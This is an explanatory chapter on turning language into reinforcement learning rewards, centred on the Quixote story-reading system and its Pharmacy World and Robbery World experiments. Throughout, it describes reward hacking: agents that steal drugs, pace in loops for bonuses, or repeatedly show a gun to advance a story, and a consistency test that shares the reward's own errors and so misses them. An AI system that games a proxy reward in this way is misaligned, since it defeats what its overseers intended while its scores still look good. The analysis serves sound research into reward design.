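# From Story-Derived Rewards to Rewards Generated by Language Models

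## What is a reward function, and why take it from language?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the largest total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and it alone defines the task.

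Usually a programmer writes the rule by hand. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also tried to get it from language, including stories about people doing the task, instructions and, more recently, the output of large language models. These programs learn from huge quantities of text and can judge an agent's behaviour or write the reward function themselves. Language is an attractive source because nearly everyone can say how an errand ought to go, but very few people can turn that into numbers that still produce the right behaviour after training.

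### An errand in numbers

For a household robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy, a state describes the situation at one moment: where the robot is, whether it has money, and whether it has the medicine. An action is anything the robot can do in that state, such as walking to the pharmacy or paying. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full if the first action earns it, at 0.9 of its value if the second does, and at 0.81 if the third does.

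Suppose the designer gives a reward of 10 for coming home with the medicine and nothing for anything else. An honest trip takes five actions: walk to the pharmacy, wait one turn in line, ask for the medicine, pay, and walk home. The reward arrives with the fifth action, so the trip is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56. Theft takes three actions (walk there, grab the medicine, walk home) and is worth 10 × 0.9², or 8.1, so the best policy is to steal. Stealing is still best if the designer removes discounting and subtracts 1 per action instead, which gives 7 for theft and 5 for the purchase. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, tested their story-reading system Quixote on a fuller version of this errand.

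The training has worked perfectly here, but the designer left something out of the reward function. The obvious fix is a penalty of 5 for taking medicine without paying, which lowers the return from theft to 3.6. But a robot that skips the queue needs only four actions and gets 7.29, more than the honest customer. A penalty of 1 for queue-jumping lowers that to 6.39 and makes honest shopping the best policy. On a busy day, when the wait is eleven turns instead of one, the return from honest shopping drops to 2.29, and both queue-jumping and theft are again better, even with the penalties.

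This example shows two separate problems. The first is that a designer can leave something out. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) repeats the researcher Nate Soares's argument that values are very hard to specify directly, because an open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), the workshop paper that described early work on Quixote, likewise starts from the difficulty programmers have in listing everything an agent should avoid. The second problem is deciding how large to make each penalty. Even after the designer has thought of queue-jumping, the right penalty depends on the length of the queue, the value of the medicine and every other number in the function. The sentence "wait your turn and pay" applies on both quiet and busy days without adjustment.

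People could also show the robot what to do, or correct it as it goes. Harrison told the Atlanta radio station WABE, in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, that giving an agent values this way would take a great many demonstrations or critiques, whereas stories are plentiful. Demonstrations also tend to be complete runs through the agent's own environment, as Harrison and colleagues point out, so whoever provides them has to know that environment. A storyteller needs to know only about pharmacies. But stories very rarely spell out the values in them, as *Learning Norms from Stories* acknowledges. And the agent can learn only from numbers, so some procedure has to turn the words into the numerical rewards that people find hard to set.

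### Reward hacking

The stealing robot is a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups and ignores the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what people want, from the proxy, which is the function the agent trains on. The pair is "hackable" if the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders. On the errand, the proxy reward of 10 for coming home ranks theft above purchase, but the robot's owner prefers purchase, so the pair is hackable.

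Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, nothing can go wrong in this sense, because no plan that scores better on the proxy is worse for the owner. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave details out as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail left in. In the pharmacy errand, the designer left out paying, queueing and not alarming the staff, so the reward was unlikely to meet that condition.

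The condition is hard to meet in general. If the robot may choose among all possible policies, including those that pick actions partly by chance, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is safe in their sense only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions ranks all policies equally. With a finite set of policies, other safe pairs always exist. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case standard, since a pair counts as hackable even if training would never find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what an experimenter can measure. It says reward hacking has occurred if the trained policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as the conduct of an ordinary customer.

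Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also describe how the proxy and true reward may rise together for a while before the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps rising. Someone who watches only the training score would see steady progress. Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts rewards inferred from human feedback as proxies, along with hand-written ones. By the same reasoning, a reward taken from a text is also a proxy.

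### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The second defect of a reward only for coming home is that it's rare. A robot that starts by acting mostly at random may try the errand many times before it gets any reward, and until then it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls the standard warning, a 1998 bicycle experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded the agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly.

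The same failure can occur with just three places in a row, home, street and pharmacy. The robot starts at home and can step forward, step back or stay put. Reaching the pharmacy gives a reward of 10 and ends the trip, and γ is again 0.9. Each step from home to the street also gives a plain bonus of 3. Going straight to the pharmacy earns 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Pacing between home and street forever earns 3 on every second action, for a total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the best policy never reaches the pharmacy.

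Potential-based shaping pays for changes in a score instead. The designer gives each state a score, its potential, written Φ (phi), and the added reward F for each move is

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

The potentials could be −6 for home, −3 for the street and 0 for the pharmacy, rising as the robot gets closer. Stepping from home to the street then adds 0.9 × (−3) + 6 = 3.3 to the reward. Stepping back subtracts 2.4. Stepping from the street into the pharmacy adds 3, on top of the 10.

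| What the robot does | Task reward alone | With the plain bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the pharmacy | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Paces between home and street for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 6 |
| Never leaves home | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every entry in the last column is exactly 6 higher than its counterpart in the first, so the gaps between the routes are unchanged. Each move adds the potential of the state where the robot arrives, and the next move subtracts it. Over a whole trip, only the potential of the starting state remains, with its sign reversed, and the starting state is the same whichever route the robot takes.

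Bahrpeyma is careful to note that a loop can earn some reward under this scheme, and one lap of pacing here earns 1.14. But the robot can't earn more overall by looping, because every other route collects the same 6 in total.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the general result as a theorem in 1999. As Bahrpeyma states it, adding a reward of this form preserves the set of optimal policies. Conversely, if a designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what its reward is, no other kind of bonus on individual moves is guaranteed to preserve that set, apart from harmless rescaling of the reward. If trips can end, the final state should have potential zero, because no later move subtracts it. If a trip ended at a wrong shop with a potential of 20, the bonus would reward the robot for going there.

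The potential does not have to be sensible to leave the best policy unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from a model that handles both images and text, and can keep revising them during training without changing the best policy, whether or not the model's scores are correct. A poor potential does affect how fast the agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the amount of experience an agent needs varies with the potential chosen. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why. For several common learning algorithms, this shaping affects learning in the same way as using the potentials as the agent's first estimates of how good each state is, so good potentials speed up learning, while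 bad ones have to be unlearned.

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. This is a serious limitation for the pharmacy errand, because if the original reward makes theft the best policy, theft stays the best policy under every potential. A designer who wants the robot to queue and pay has to change the objective itself, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover that change. Rewards written by language models often lack the guarantee too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its model-written rewards are not potential-based and do not carry it. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which route it prefers, and a bonus on every step can make it more rewarding for the agent to delay finishing.

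### Four jobs, and four ways of doing them

Turning any text into a reward involves four jobs. One is choosing what to reward. For example, in the line "It was raining, so she waited in line under the awning, paid, and went home," waiting and paying probably matter and the awning probably doesn't, but nothing in the grammar marks the difference.

The words then have to be matched to the agent's world. The robot may have an action for standing still but none for "waiting in line", and standing still counts as queueing only in the right part of the shop. Harrison and colleagues observe that storytellers usually don't know what the agent can do, so a story can contain actions the agent lacks and skip ones it needs. The reward amounts also have to be set, and the problem with the eleven-turn queue arose at this step. Harrison and colleagues knew of no definitive technique for setting them.

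The remaining job is to check the result. The training score can't do this, because it keeps rising while a robot hacks its reward. Instead, a person can watch the trained agent, or the designer can use a separate, trusted measure of success. The jobs also depend on each other. If the system has matched "paid" to the wrong action, a larger reward for paying reinforces that action more strongly.

Scalability and brittleness determine how useful any method of doing these jobs can be. Scalability describes how much more human work, data and computing a method needs as tasks multiply and environments get larger. A method that requires a person to match each phrase to an action may work for one pharmacy but be impractical for a city. Brittleness is the tendency of a small error in the reward to produce bad behaviour. The hand-written fines were brittle because they worked for a wait of one turn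 but failed for a wait of eleven.

Researchers have tried four main ways to get rewards from language. Story-derived rewards, used in Quixote, come from the usual order of events in many stories about one situation, and the agent earns reward for following that order. Instruction-conditioned rewards measure how well the agent's behaviour fits an instruction, such as "bring the medicine from the pharmacy". A language-model scorer reads a description of what the agent did and returns a verdict, a preference or a number, which serves as the reward. With reward code, a language model writes the reward function as a program, and the agent trains on it as it would on one written by hand.

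## How did Quixote turn stories into rewards?

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison developed Quixote at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, they hypothesised that a program able to read and understand stories could learn the values that a culture holds tacitly. For example, people rarely write a story to explain that customers pay, but they mention paying because it is part of the errand. In a 2016 Science Friday radio interview, *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, Riedl said that people who tell even a very simple story tend to describe what should happen, so their characters stand in line, behave politely and don't steal.

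The WABE interviewer suggested that Riedl was putting his own ethics into the robot. Riedl replied that the values come from the people the researchers choose to tell the stories. That choice is itself a decision about values, and nothing in Quixote can correct a bad one. Riedl also said that the stories were simple, with clear right and wrong answers, because AI could not yet understand novels or films. Quixote needed many short accounts of the same ordinary situation and a procedure for finding what they had in common.

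### From sentences to a plot graph

That procedure already existed in Scheherazade, a program that Boyang Li, Riedl and others had built to generate stories and interactive games about everyday situations. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013) explains that earlier story generators needed someone to write a model of each fictional world by hand, which took too much work to repeat for every topic. Scheherazade learns the model from a crowd instead.

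*Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) used a bank robbery as its example. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote typical accounts of a robbery involving a robber called John and a teller called Sally. The instructions asked for one verb per sentence and ruled out pronouns, conditionals and compound sentences. Language software of the time could process simple sentences such as "John waits in line" but was unreliable on complex prose.

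Scheherazade then groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters, and each cluster becomes an event. "John waits in line" and "John stands in the queue" should end up in the same cluster. Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues explain in *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative* that the program works out the grammar of each sentence and then compares the words using WordNet, a database of word meanings. In the robbery stories the clusters reached 80.4% purity, so about four in five sentences were in a cluster where most of the other sentences described the same event. Li and colleagues also dropped any cluster with fewer than four sentences, which limits what the method can reward. For example, the awning outside the pharmacy doesn't become an event if only one storyteller mentions it.

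The program then learns the order of events. For every pair of events, it counts how often each one comes first in the stories. It accepts an ordering that occurs more than 60% of the time, the threshold Li and colleagues used. It can also accept an ordering that falls slightly short of the threshold if this brings the distances between events in the model closer to their average distances in the stories.

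Some events also rule each other out. To find these pairs, Scheherazade calculates their mutual information, which measures how well the presence or absence of one event predicts the other. If E₁ and E₂ are each 1 when a story contains the event and 0 when it doesn't, then

MI = Σ p(E₁, E₂) × log [ p(E₁, E₂) ÷ ( p(E₁) × p(E₂) ) ],

where the sum runs over the four possible combinations. Take 40 pharmacy stories, 20 with a visit to a clinic and 20 with a visit to a doctor's office. If no story contains both visits, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If the visits are unrelated, with 10 stories in each combination, it is 0. But it is also 0.69 if 20 stories contain both visits and 20 contain neither, because one visit still predicts the other perfectly. The program therefore also checks that the two terms for "one event without the other" add up to more than zero. They add up to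 0.69 in the first case and to 0 in the last, so only the first pair counts as mutually exclusive. Li and colleagues set the threshold for mutual information at 0.05.

The result is a plot graph, which consists of the events, the order they must follow and the pairs that exclude each other. In the robbery graph, John can hand Sally a note or pull out a gun, but not both. Sometimes one event must come before another and also excludes it. The second event could then never happen, so the program usually marks both as optional.

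Li and colleagues obtained 31 events and at least 149,148 sequences from 60 stories. Almost all of these sequences are ones no storyteller wrote, and some make little sense. Guzdial and colleagues found that, in their graph for a movie date, John could meet Sally at the theatre and then had to drive to her house. Some storytellers had started at home and others at the theatre, so the program had too little evidence about how the date began.

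The bank robbery also shows a gap in the argument about values. Scheherazade learns how people expect a situation to unfold, whether or not anyone should imitate the behavior. The result teaches good conduct only if someone picks a suitable situation as well as suitable storytellers.

### Keeping the agent's place in the story

Quixote takes the sequences that the plot graph allows and merges them into a trajectory tree. It adds one sequence at a time, starting from the root. As long as the next event is already on the current branch, it follows that branch, and where the event is missing, it adds a new one. Suppose the graph allows only three stories about the pharmacy. In the first, the customer enters the bank, withdraws money, enters the pharmacy, buys strong drugs and goes home. The second is the same except that the customer buys weak drugs. In the third, the customer already has cash,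 so the story begins at the pharmacy and ends with weak drugs. The tree looks like this:

```
start
 ├─ enter bank ─ withdraw money ─ enter pharmacy
 │                                 ├─ buy strong drugs ─ go home
 │                                 └─ buy weak drugs ─── go home
 └─ enter pharmacy ─ buy weak drugs ─ go home
```

A person or program then has to match each event to an action or a state in the agent's world. Quixote adds the agent's place in the tree to the state, so standing outside the bank at the start of the errand is a different state from standing there after leaving the bank. An action earns a reward only if it completes an event that comes directly after the agent's current place in the tree. That event then becomes the agent's new place.

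The size of the reward depends on how common the event is:

reward = base reward × share of stories that contain the event.

Anything that does not advance the story earns −1. With a base reward of 10, the three stories give these amounts:

| What the agent does | Stories containing it | Reward if it advances the story |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the bank | 2 of 3 | 6.67 |
| Withdraws money | 2 of 3 | 6.67 |
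| Enters the pharmacy | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Buys strong drugs | 1 of 3 | 3.33 |
| Buys weak drugs | 2 of 3 | 6.67 |
| Goes home | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Anything else | – | −1 |

Without the tree, the agent could earn a reward of 6.67 by entering the bank, lose 1 by leaving, and go back in for another 6.67. Each round trip would gain 5.67, so the agent would have no reason ever to reach the pharmacy. With the tree, the first entry moves the agent to "enter bank", where the only next event is "withdraw money", so leaving and entering again loses 2.

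The tree also makes theft unattractive, although nobody has written a penalty specifically for it. Suppose the agent withdraws money, enters the pharmacy and then pockets the drugs. It has earned 23.33 before the theft. It loses 1 for taking the drugs and another 1 for going home, because in the tree "go home" comes only after a purchase. The thief finishes with 21.33, while an agent that follows the second story collects 40, or 39 if it first has to ask the pharmacist. These totals leave out the penalty for walking, which is the same for both. The designer doesn't have to list everything the agent should avoid, because the stories describe what is acceptable and the agent loses reward for anything else.

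This method is closely related to potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the reward for each event works like the change in a score that rises as the agent moves through the tree, so going in circles earns nothing. But the score doesn't return to zero at the end of the trip, so shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply. As the designers intended, honest customers finish with more reward than thieves.

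The reward amounts are the weaker part of the design. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, justify the weighting by arguing that people include an event more often if it matters more to the outcome. That is plausible for buying the drugs and going home. But Harrison and colleagues also acknowledge that storytellers leave out steps they find obvious. Good manners are often obvious, so a storyteller who always waits in line may not mention it. In the three-story example, weak drugs earn twice as much reward as strong ones just because more of the stories mention them.

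The weighting also sets only the proportions between events, so the researchers still have to choose the base reward. A poor choice brings back the problem of the hand-written penalties. If the honest customer in the example has to wait 18 turns at −1 each, the total for the purchase falls from 39 to 21, and theft is again the best policy.

### The Pharmacy World experiment

Harrison and colleagues tested the method in Pharmacy World, a map of squares with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to return to the house with strong or weak drugs, preferably strong. Weak drugs require only money, while strong drugs also require a prescription. To get a prescription, the agent has to be examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination fails 25% of the time. The agent can also steal what it needs. Harrison and Riedl included the weak drugs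 so that an agent without a prescription could always finish the errand without stealing.

The tree came from 213 stories and had 827 nodes, one for each event at a particular point in a story. Harrison and colleagues describe the stories as manually authored. More specifically, Harrison and Riedl wrote earlier that they built one plot graph by hand and used it to generate the stories. The graph's 13 events include leaving the house, getting or failing to get a prescription, withdrawing money and buying either kind of drug, but not waiting in line. The experiment could therefore show whether the agent bought its drugs or stole them, but not whether it learned the queueing and politeness that Riedl described on the radio.

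The researchers also matched the events to the agent's world by hand. Most events corresponded directly to an action, but getting a prescription did not. They attached that reward to a successful examination, and the reward for not getting a prescription to a failed one. They set the base reward at 10, weighted it by each event's share of the stories, and gave −1 for everything else. They chose 10 because it worked in practice, and they expected other environments to need a different number.

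The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, the estimate moves part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the highest estimate for any action in the next state. In Pharmacy World it moved half of the way each time, and future rewards were not discounted. At first the agent picked a random action 80% of the time so that it would try many routes. That share shrank over 200,000 training episodes. The agent also learned by trial and error to ask tellers and pharmacists for what it needed, which is not an event in the plot graph, because it could not withdraw money or buy drugs otherwise.

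The trained agent followed one of three courses, depending on the examination results. The second column lists the chance of each course, calculated from the 25% failure rate and assuming the two examinations are independent.

| Examinations | Chance | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic succeeds | 75% | Clinic, bank, pharmacy, buys strong drugs, home |
| The clinic fails, the doctor succeeds | 18.75% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy, buys strong drugs, home |
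| Both fail | 6.25% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy, buys weak drugs, home |

The stories allowed all three courses, and the agent never stole, even after two failed examinations. This is good evidence that the tree and the reward rule work together when the matching is perfect. When Harrison and colleagues removed events or matched them ambiguously in later tests, the agent sometimes went back to stealing.

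### Did people find the agent humanlike?

Harrison and colleagues then asked people to compare Quixote's agent with two others. The naive agent had trained for the same number of episodes but was rewarded only for coming home with drugs. For the human-authored agent, three people who did not know the research played through each combination of examination results, and the agent copied whatever most of them did. The 83 participants made 199 comparisons. In each, a participant watched replays of two agents and said which was more humanlike, or that they were equally so.

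| Result of the examinations | Compared with | Quixote more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | Naive agent | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| First fails | Naive agent | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Both fail | Naive agent | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| No failure | Human-authored agent | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| First fails | Human-authored agent | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Both fail | Human-authored agent | 8 | 20 | 5 |

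Quixote clearly beat the naive agent in all three situations. The naive agent was easy to beat because its reward gave it no reason to pay for anything, but beating it was the researchers' main aim. They had also predicted that Quixote would look about as human as the human-authored agent, which was true only when the first examination succeeded.

In that situation the two agents behaved identically, yet 12 of the 33 judgements still named one of them as more humanlike, and 9 of those 12 favoured the human-authored agent. The individual judgements were evidently noisy, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. Quixote's agent lost by more after a failed examination, 13 to 3 and 20 to 8, because the two agents behaved differently there. When the clinic could not provide a prescription, the human-authored agent kept trying to get one before doing anything else, while Quixote's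 agent went to the bank first and then to the doctor because that was more efficient.

Harrison and colleagues suggest that people prefer to finish one task before starting another, and propose adding this preference as a general rule. The agent could not have learned it from the reward. Quixote rewards events according to how often they occur in the stories, so two allowed sequences with the same events earn the same reward, and the penalty for each extra step makes the agent favor the one with fewer steps. The plot graph also records only whether an order is allowed, not whether people usually follow it. The agent therefore learned to follow whichever acceptable story earned the most reward on its map, which was not always the one a person would act out.

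### How much of the reward was automatic?

Harrison and colleagues write in the abstract of a companion paper that Quixote uses stories to "automatically engineer a reward function". In Pharmacy World, the automation began after the researchers had written the plot graph, matched its events to the agent's world, and chosen the base reward and the penalty. The software then turned the graph into stories and the stories into a tree, calculated each event's share, and trained the agent. The researchers inspected the resulting policy themselves.

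They wrote the stories by hand because earlier work had already evaluated how Scheherazade cleans up crowdsourced stories, and hand-written ones gave them better control when testing the new parts. But in that earlier work, Li and colleagues had also built the robbery graph partly by hand, rejecting stories that broke the language rules, correcting the clusters and naming the events. They meant the corrections to stand in for a second round of crowdsourcing that they had not yet built. Quixote did learn from crowdsourced stories in the companion paper, which used a simulated bank robbery and weighted each reward by how closely the action matched the event.

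The rule that customers pay came from the researchers, who left theft out of the plot graph. The Pharmacy World experiment therefore showed that the reward could pass this rule on to the agent, but it did not test the hypothesis that stories carry a culture's values. The manual matching also weakened the advantage that stories were supposed to have over demonstrations, because whoever matched the events to Pharmacy World had to know exactly which actions and states it contained.

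## Where did story-derived rewards break, and what stopped them growing?

In the main Pharmacy World experiment, Harrison and colleagues matched every story event to the right action by hand. Software will sometimes fail to match an event or match it to the wrong action, so they simulated both errors in Pharmacy World to see whether the agent would still buy its drugs. Their companion experiment, Robbery World, used automatic matching on crowdsourced stories.

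### When an event is missing

To imitate a missed match, Harrison and colleagues removed one event at a time from the trajectory tree, built the reward from what was left and retrained the agent with the same settings. After most deletions, the new policy still followed an acceptable story. But the agent stole when they removed Withdraw Money, Buy Strong Drugs or Buy Weak Drugs.

In these three cases, the agent had another way to get what it needed. If "go to pharmacy" disappears from the tree, the agent still has to walk there, because that is where the drugs are. But it can get money or drugs either by asking for them first or by picking them up without asking, which takes one action fewer. Only the reward for asking, the honest action, made the extra step worthwhile. Counting the harmless deletions therefore makes the method look more robust than it was, because the few harmful ones brought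 back the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent.

Some of these failures could also be hard to spot. The agent needs weak drugs on only about one trip in sixteen, so if it was trained without Buy Weak Drugs, it might shop honestly on most trips, and someone who watched only a few could miss the theft.

Harrison and colleagues deleted only one event at a time and described the results as preliminary. Real software could miss several events at once, and some of what matters may never appear in the stories. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that stories may lack the detail needed for complex behaviour such as driving. "John drove to the bank" is a single event, but the drive involves hundreds of decisions about speed and distance, and the sentence provides no reward for any of them. They proposed learning norms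 from records of what people do, but tested this only on simulated people who followed rules the researchers had written.

### When an event matches the wrong action

For the other test, Harrison and colleagues wrote a short label for each of the agent's actions and used word2vec to compare the labels with the story events. Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The researchers averaged the vectors of the words in each phrase, then took the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Every pair that scored above a threshold counted as a match, so one event could match several actions.

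Many of the extra matches were harmless. "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside and going outside, but only one of those actions is available at any moment, so the agent never has to choose between them. Extra matches also did no harm when all the matched actions were acceptable. But "Buy Strong Drugs" matched both "Purchase Strong Drugs" and "Pick Up Strong Drugs", which differs from it only in the verb. Picking up the drugs without asking the pharmacist is theft, and the agent now earned a reward for it as a step that advanced the story.

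A simplified calculation shows how little it takes to tip the agent towards theft. Suppose that asking the pharmacist earns no reward, which fits the plot graph that Harrison and Riedl published, since it has no event for asking. Suppose also that every story includes the purchase, so its frequency doesn't lower the reward. Finally, multiply the base reward of 10 by the match score, a remedy that Harrison and colleagues suggest. Asking costs 1, so the totals at the counter are:

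buying = −1 + 10 × match score of "purchase"

stealing = 10 × match score of "pick up"

Buying wins only if its match score is more than 0.1 higher. The scores in this table are made up for illustration:

| How the event is matched | Ask, then buy | Pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Only to "purchase", with a score of 1 | 9 | −1 |
| To both, with the same full reward | 9 | 10 |
| To both, with scores of 0.90 and 0.75 | 8 | 7.5 |
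| To both, with scores of 0.85 and 0.80 | 7.5 | 8 |
| To neither, because the event is missing | −2 | −1 |

The last row is the deletion test. With no reward for either action, buying costs 2 and stealing costs 1, so the agent steals.

A larger base reward helps only if the software gives the honest action the higher score. In that case, with a base of 100, the scores need to differ by only 0.01. If "pick up" scores higher, a larger base reward increases the advantage of stealing. Quixote's weighting by frequency also makes the problem worse. If only half of the stories mention buying strong drugs, the reward for it is halved and the scores have to differ by 0.2. Harrison and colleagues conclude that someone has to tune the reward precisely wherever an event can match an unacceptable action.

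The same researchers also faced the problem of setting reward amounts in later work. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built a text game in which a superhero can either shoot a bank robber or persuade him to surrender. They deliberately made the violent route shorter, and warn that the agent may still take it if the reward for good conduct has the wrong weight relative to the task reward. They also point out that adding the two rewards can produce a compromise in which the agent neither behaves well nor finishes the task.

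### Robbery World

Robbery World simulates a bank robbery with three characters: John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. There are 97 possible actions, such as handing over an item, pulling out a gun or pressing the alarm, and only one can happen at a time. A single policy chooses every character's actions. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies.

Harrison and colleagues first trained the agent without stories. When they rewarded it for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded it for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with anyone. Neither result resembles the robberies people describe, so the stories contained information that these rewards lacked.

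The researchers then used the 60 crowdsourced robbery stories from the earlier work on Scheherazade. After cleaning, these produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events. To match an event to an action, the software compared the action's label with every sentence in the event's cluster and averaged the scores. It removed any event with no match above the threshold from all the plots, which left many of them identical. Harrison and colleagues tried three thresholds:

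| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Carried out a robbery without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Behaved much as it did with hand-matched events |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Had John show Sally the gun for many different events |

At 0.8, the software found no match for the events involving the police, so the robbery no longer included the police. At 0.7, it still missed two events, Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The agent included both anyway because the environment didn't let it reach later events without them, as with the harmless deletions in Pharmacy World.

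At a threshold of 0.6, the software accepted matches that made no sense. For example, nothing the agent could do corresponded to "John sees Sally", but showing her the gun scored high enough to count. The tree prevents the agent from earning a reward for the same event more than once, but several different events matched the same action. John could therefore advance through the story by repeatedly showing the gun.

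The reward amounts also left less margin for error than in Pharmacy World. A matched action earned 2 multiplied by its match score, and every other action received a reward of −1. Leaving discounting aside, an honest action that needs one extra, unrewarded step would have to score more than 0.5 above a shorter, dishonest one to earn more in total. But the scores of two actions that both pass a threshold of 0.6 can differ by at most 0.4. If the agent had faced the choice between buying and stealing with these settings, and both actions had matched, stealing would always have earned more reward.

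### Consistent with what?

Harrison and colleagues called a policy consistent if the agent's best sequence of actions corresponded to one of the plots used for training. Every policy Quixote produced met this definition, including the one at 0.6. They noticed the odd use of the gun only when they looked at the actions themselves, and they acknowledged that most people would probably find the behaviour unnatural.

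The policy passed the consistency test because the test used the same matches as the reward. When John showed the gun, the software recorded that he had seen Sally and rewarded the agent for that event. The test then counted the event as complete. Because a wrong match affected the reward and the test equally, the test could not detect it. Nor could it detect events that matching had removed. At 0.8, only three plots remained, and matching had removed the police from all of them. The agent followed one of these plots, so its robbery without police counted as consistent.

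Theft could satisfy this definition in the Pharmacy World deletion test. Once the software has removed Buy Strong Drugs from every plot, going home can come directly after entering the pharmacy. A thief who enters, takes the drugs and goes home has completed all the remaining events in the right order. Harrison and colleagues could recognise the theft because they still judged the agent by what the original stories allowed.

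Testing a policy against the source of its own reward can show whether the agent learned the behavior that the reward function rewards. The two agents trained without stories failed this test, so the story reward did change what the agent learned. But the test cannot show whether the function rewards the right behavior, because that requires a measure from outside the system. The 83 participants in the Pharmacy World study provided one, but they watched only the agent with hand-matched events. Neither paper reports a study of what people thought of the automatically matched agents.

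### Why the trees grew so quickly

The number of plots rises steeply because events can often happen in more than one order. If n events can happen in any order, there are n! (n factorial) possible sequences. That makes 120 sequences for five events and 3,628,800 for ten. Most real scenarios have rules about order that reduce the number, but it can still be enormous. Purdy and Riedl (2016), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used plot graphs to work out which events a storyteller had left out, and counted the stories that each graph allowed:

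| Plot graph | Events | Possible stories |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 19 | 21,016 |
| Bank robbery, shortened | 28 | 127,116 |
| Bank robbery, complete | 34 | More than 30 million |

Generating every story from the robbery graph was impractical, so six events were removed, which cut the number of stories by a factor of more than 200. The complete graph came from the same collection of stories as the 350,000 plots in Robbery World, so the number of stories evidently depends heavily on how the software builds the graph.

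Harrison and colleagues point out that the learning problem grows only in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, but that number can grow quickly. The agent's place in the tree is part of the state, so a tree with 6,047 nodes gives the agent up to 6,047 versions of the bank to learn about. Harrison and colleagues considered the longer training acceptable because Quixote should need to run only once for each environment.

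They also saw the small trees in Robbery World as some evidence, though not proof, that the method would scale better in practice than the 350,000 plots suggested. But the trees were small because the software had discarded events. The smallest tree no longer included the police, and the one that kept the most plots relied on false matches. A richer environment would have suitable actions for more of the events, so its tree would keep more of them and grow again.

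Part of the growth came from using a tree, which stores every order of events separately. The rules in a plot graph depend only on which events have already happened, so the set of completed events would be enough to apply them. Ten events that can happen in any order have 1,024 such sets, compared with 3,628,800 full sequences. Even so, each additional event could double the number of sets.

A smaller structure would not reduce the human work. Every new kind of errand needs its own stories, and someone has to choose a base reward for every new environment, as the change from 10 to 2 shows. *Learning Norms from Stories*, by Harrison, Riedl and their co-authors, describes the crowdsourced stories as still expensive. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a later project that also involved Riedl, criticises the earlier technique for needing dozens of example stories.

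### Five problems for later methods

Any later method of turning language into rewards should be judged on all five problems found in these experiments together, because progress on one can make another worse. In Robbery World, for example, lowering the threshold recovered missing events but also added false matches and made the tree about 50 times larger.

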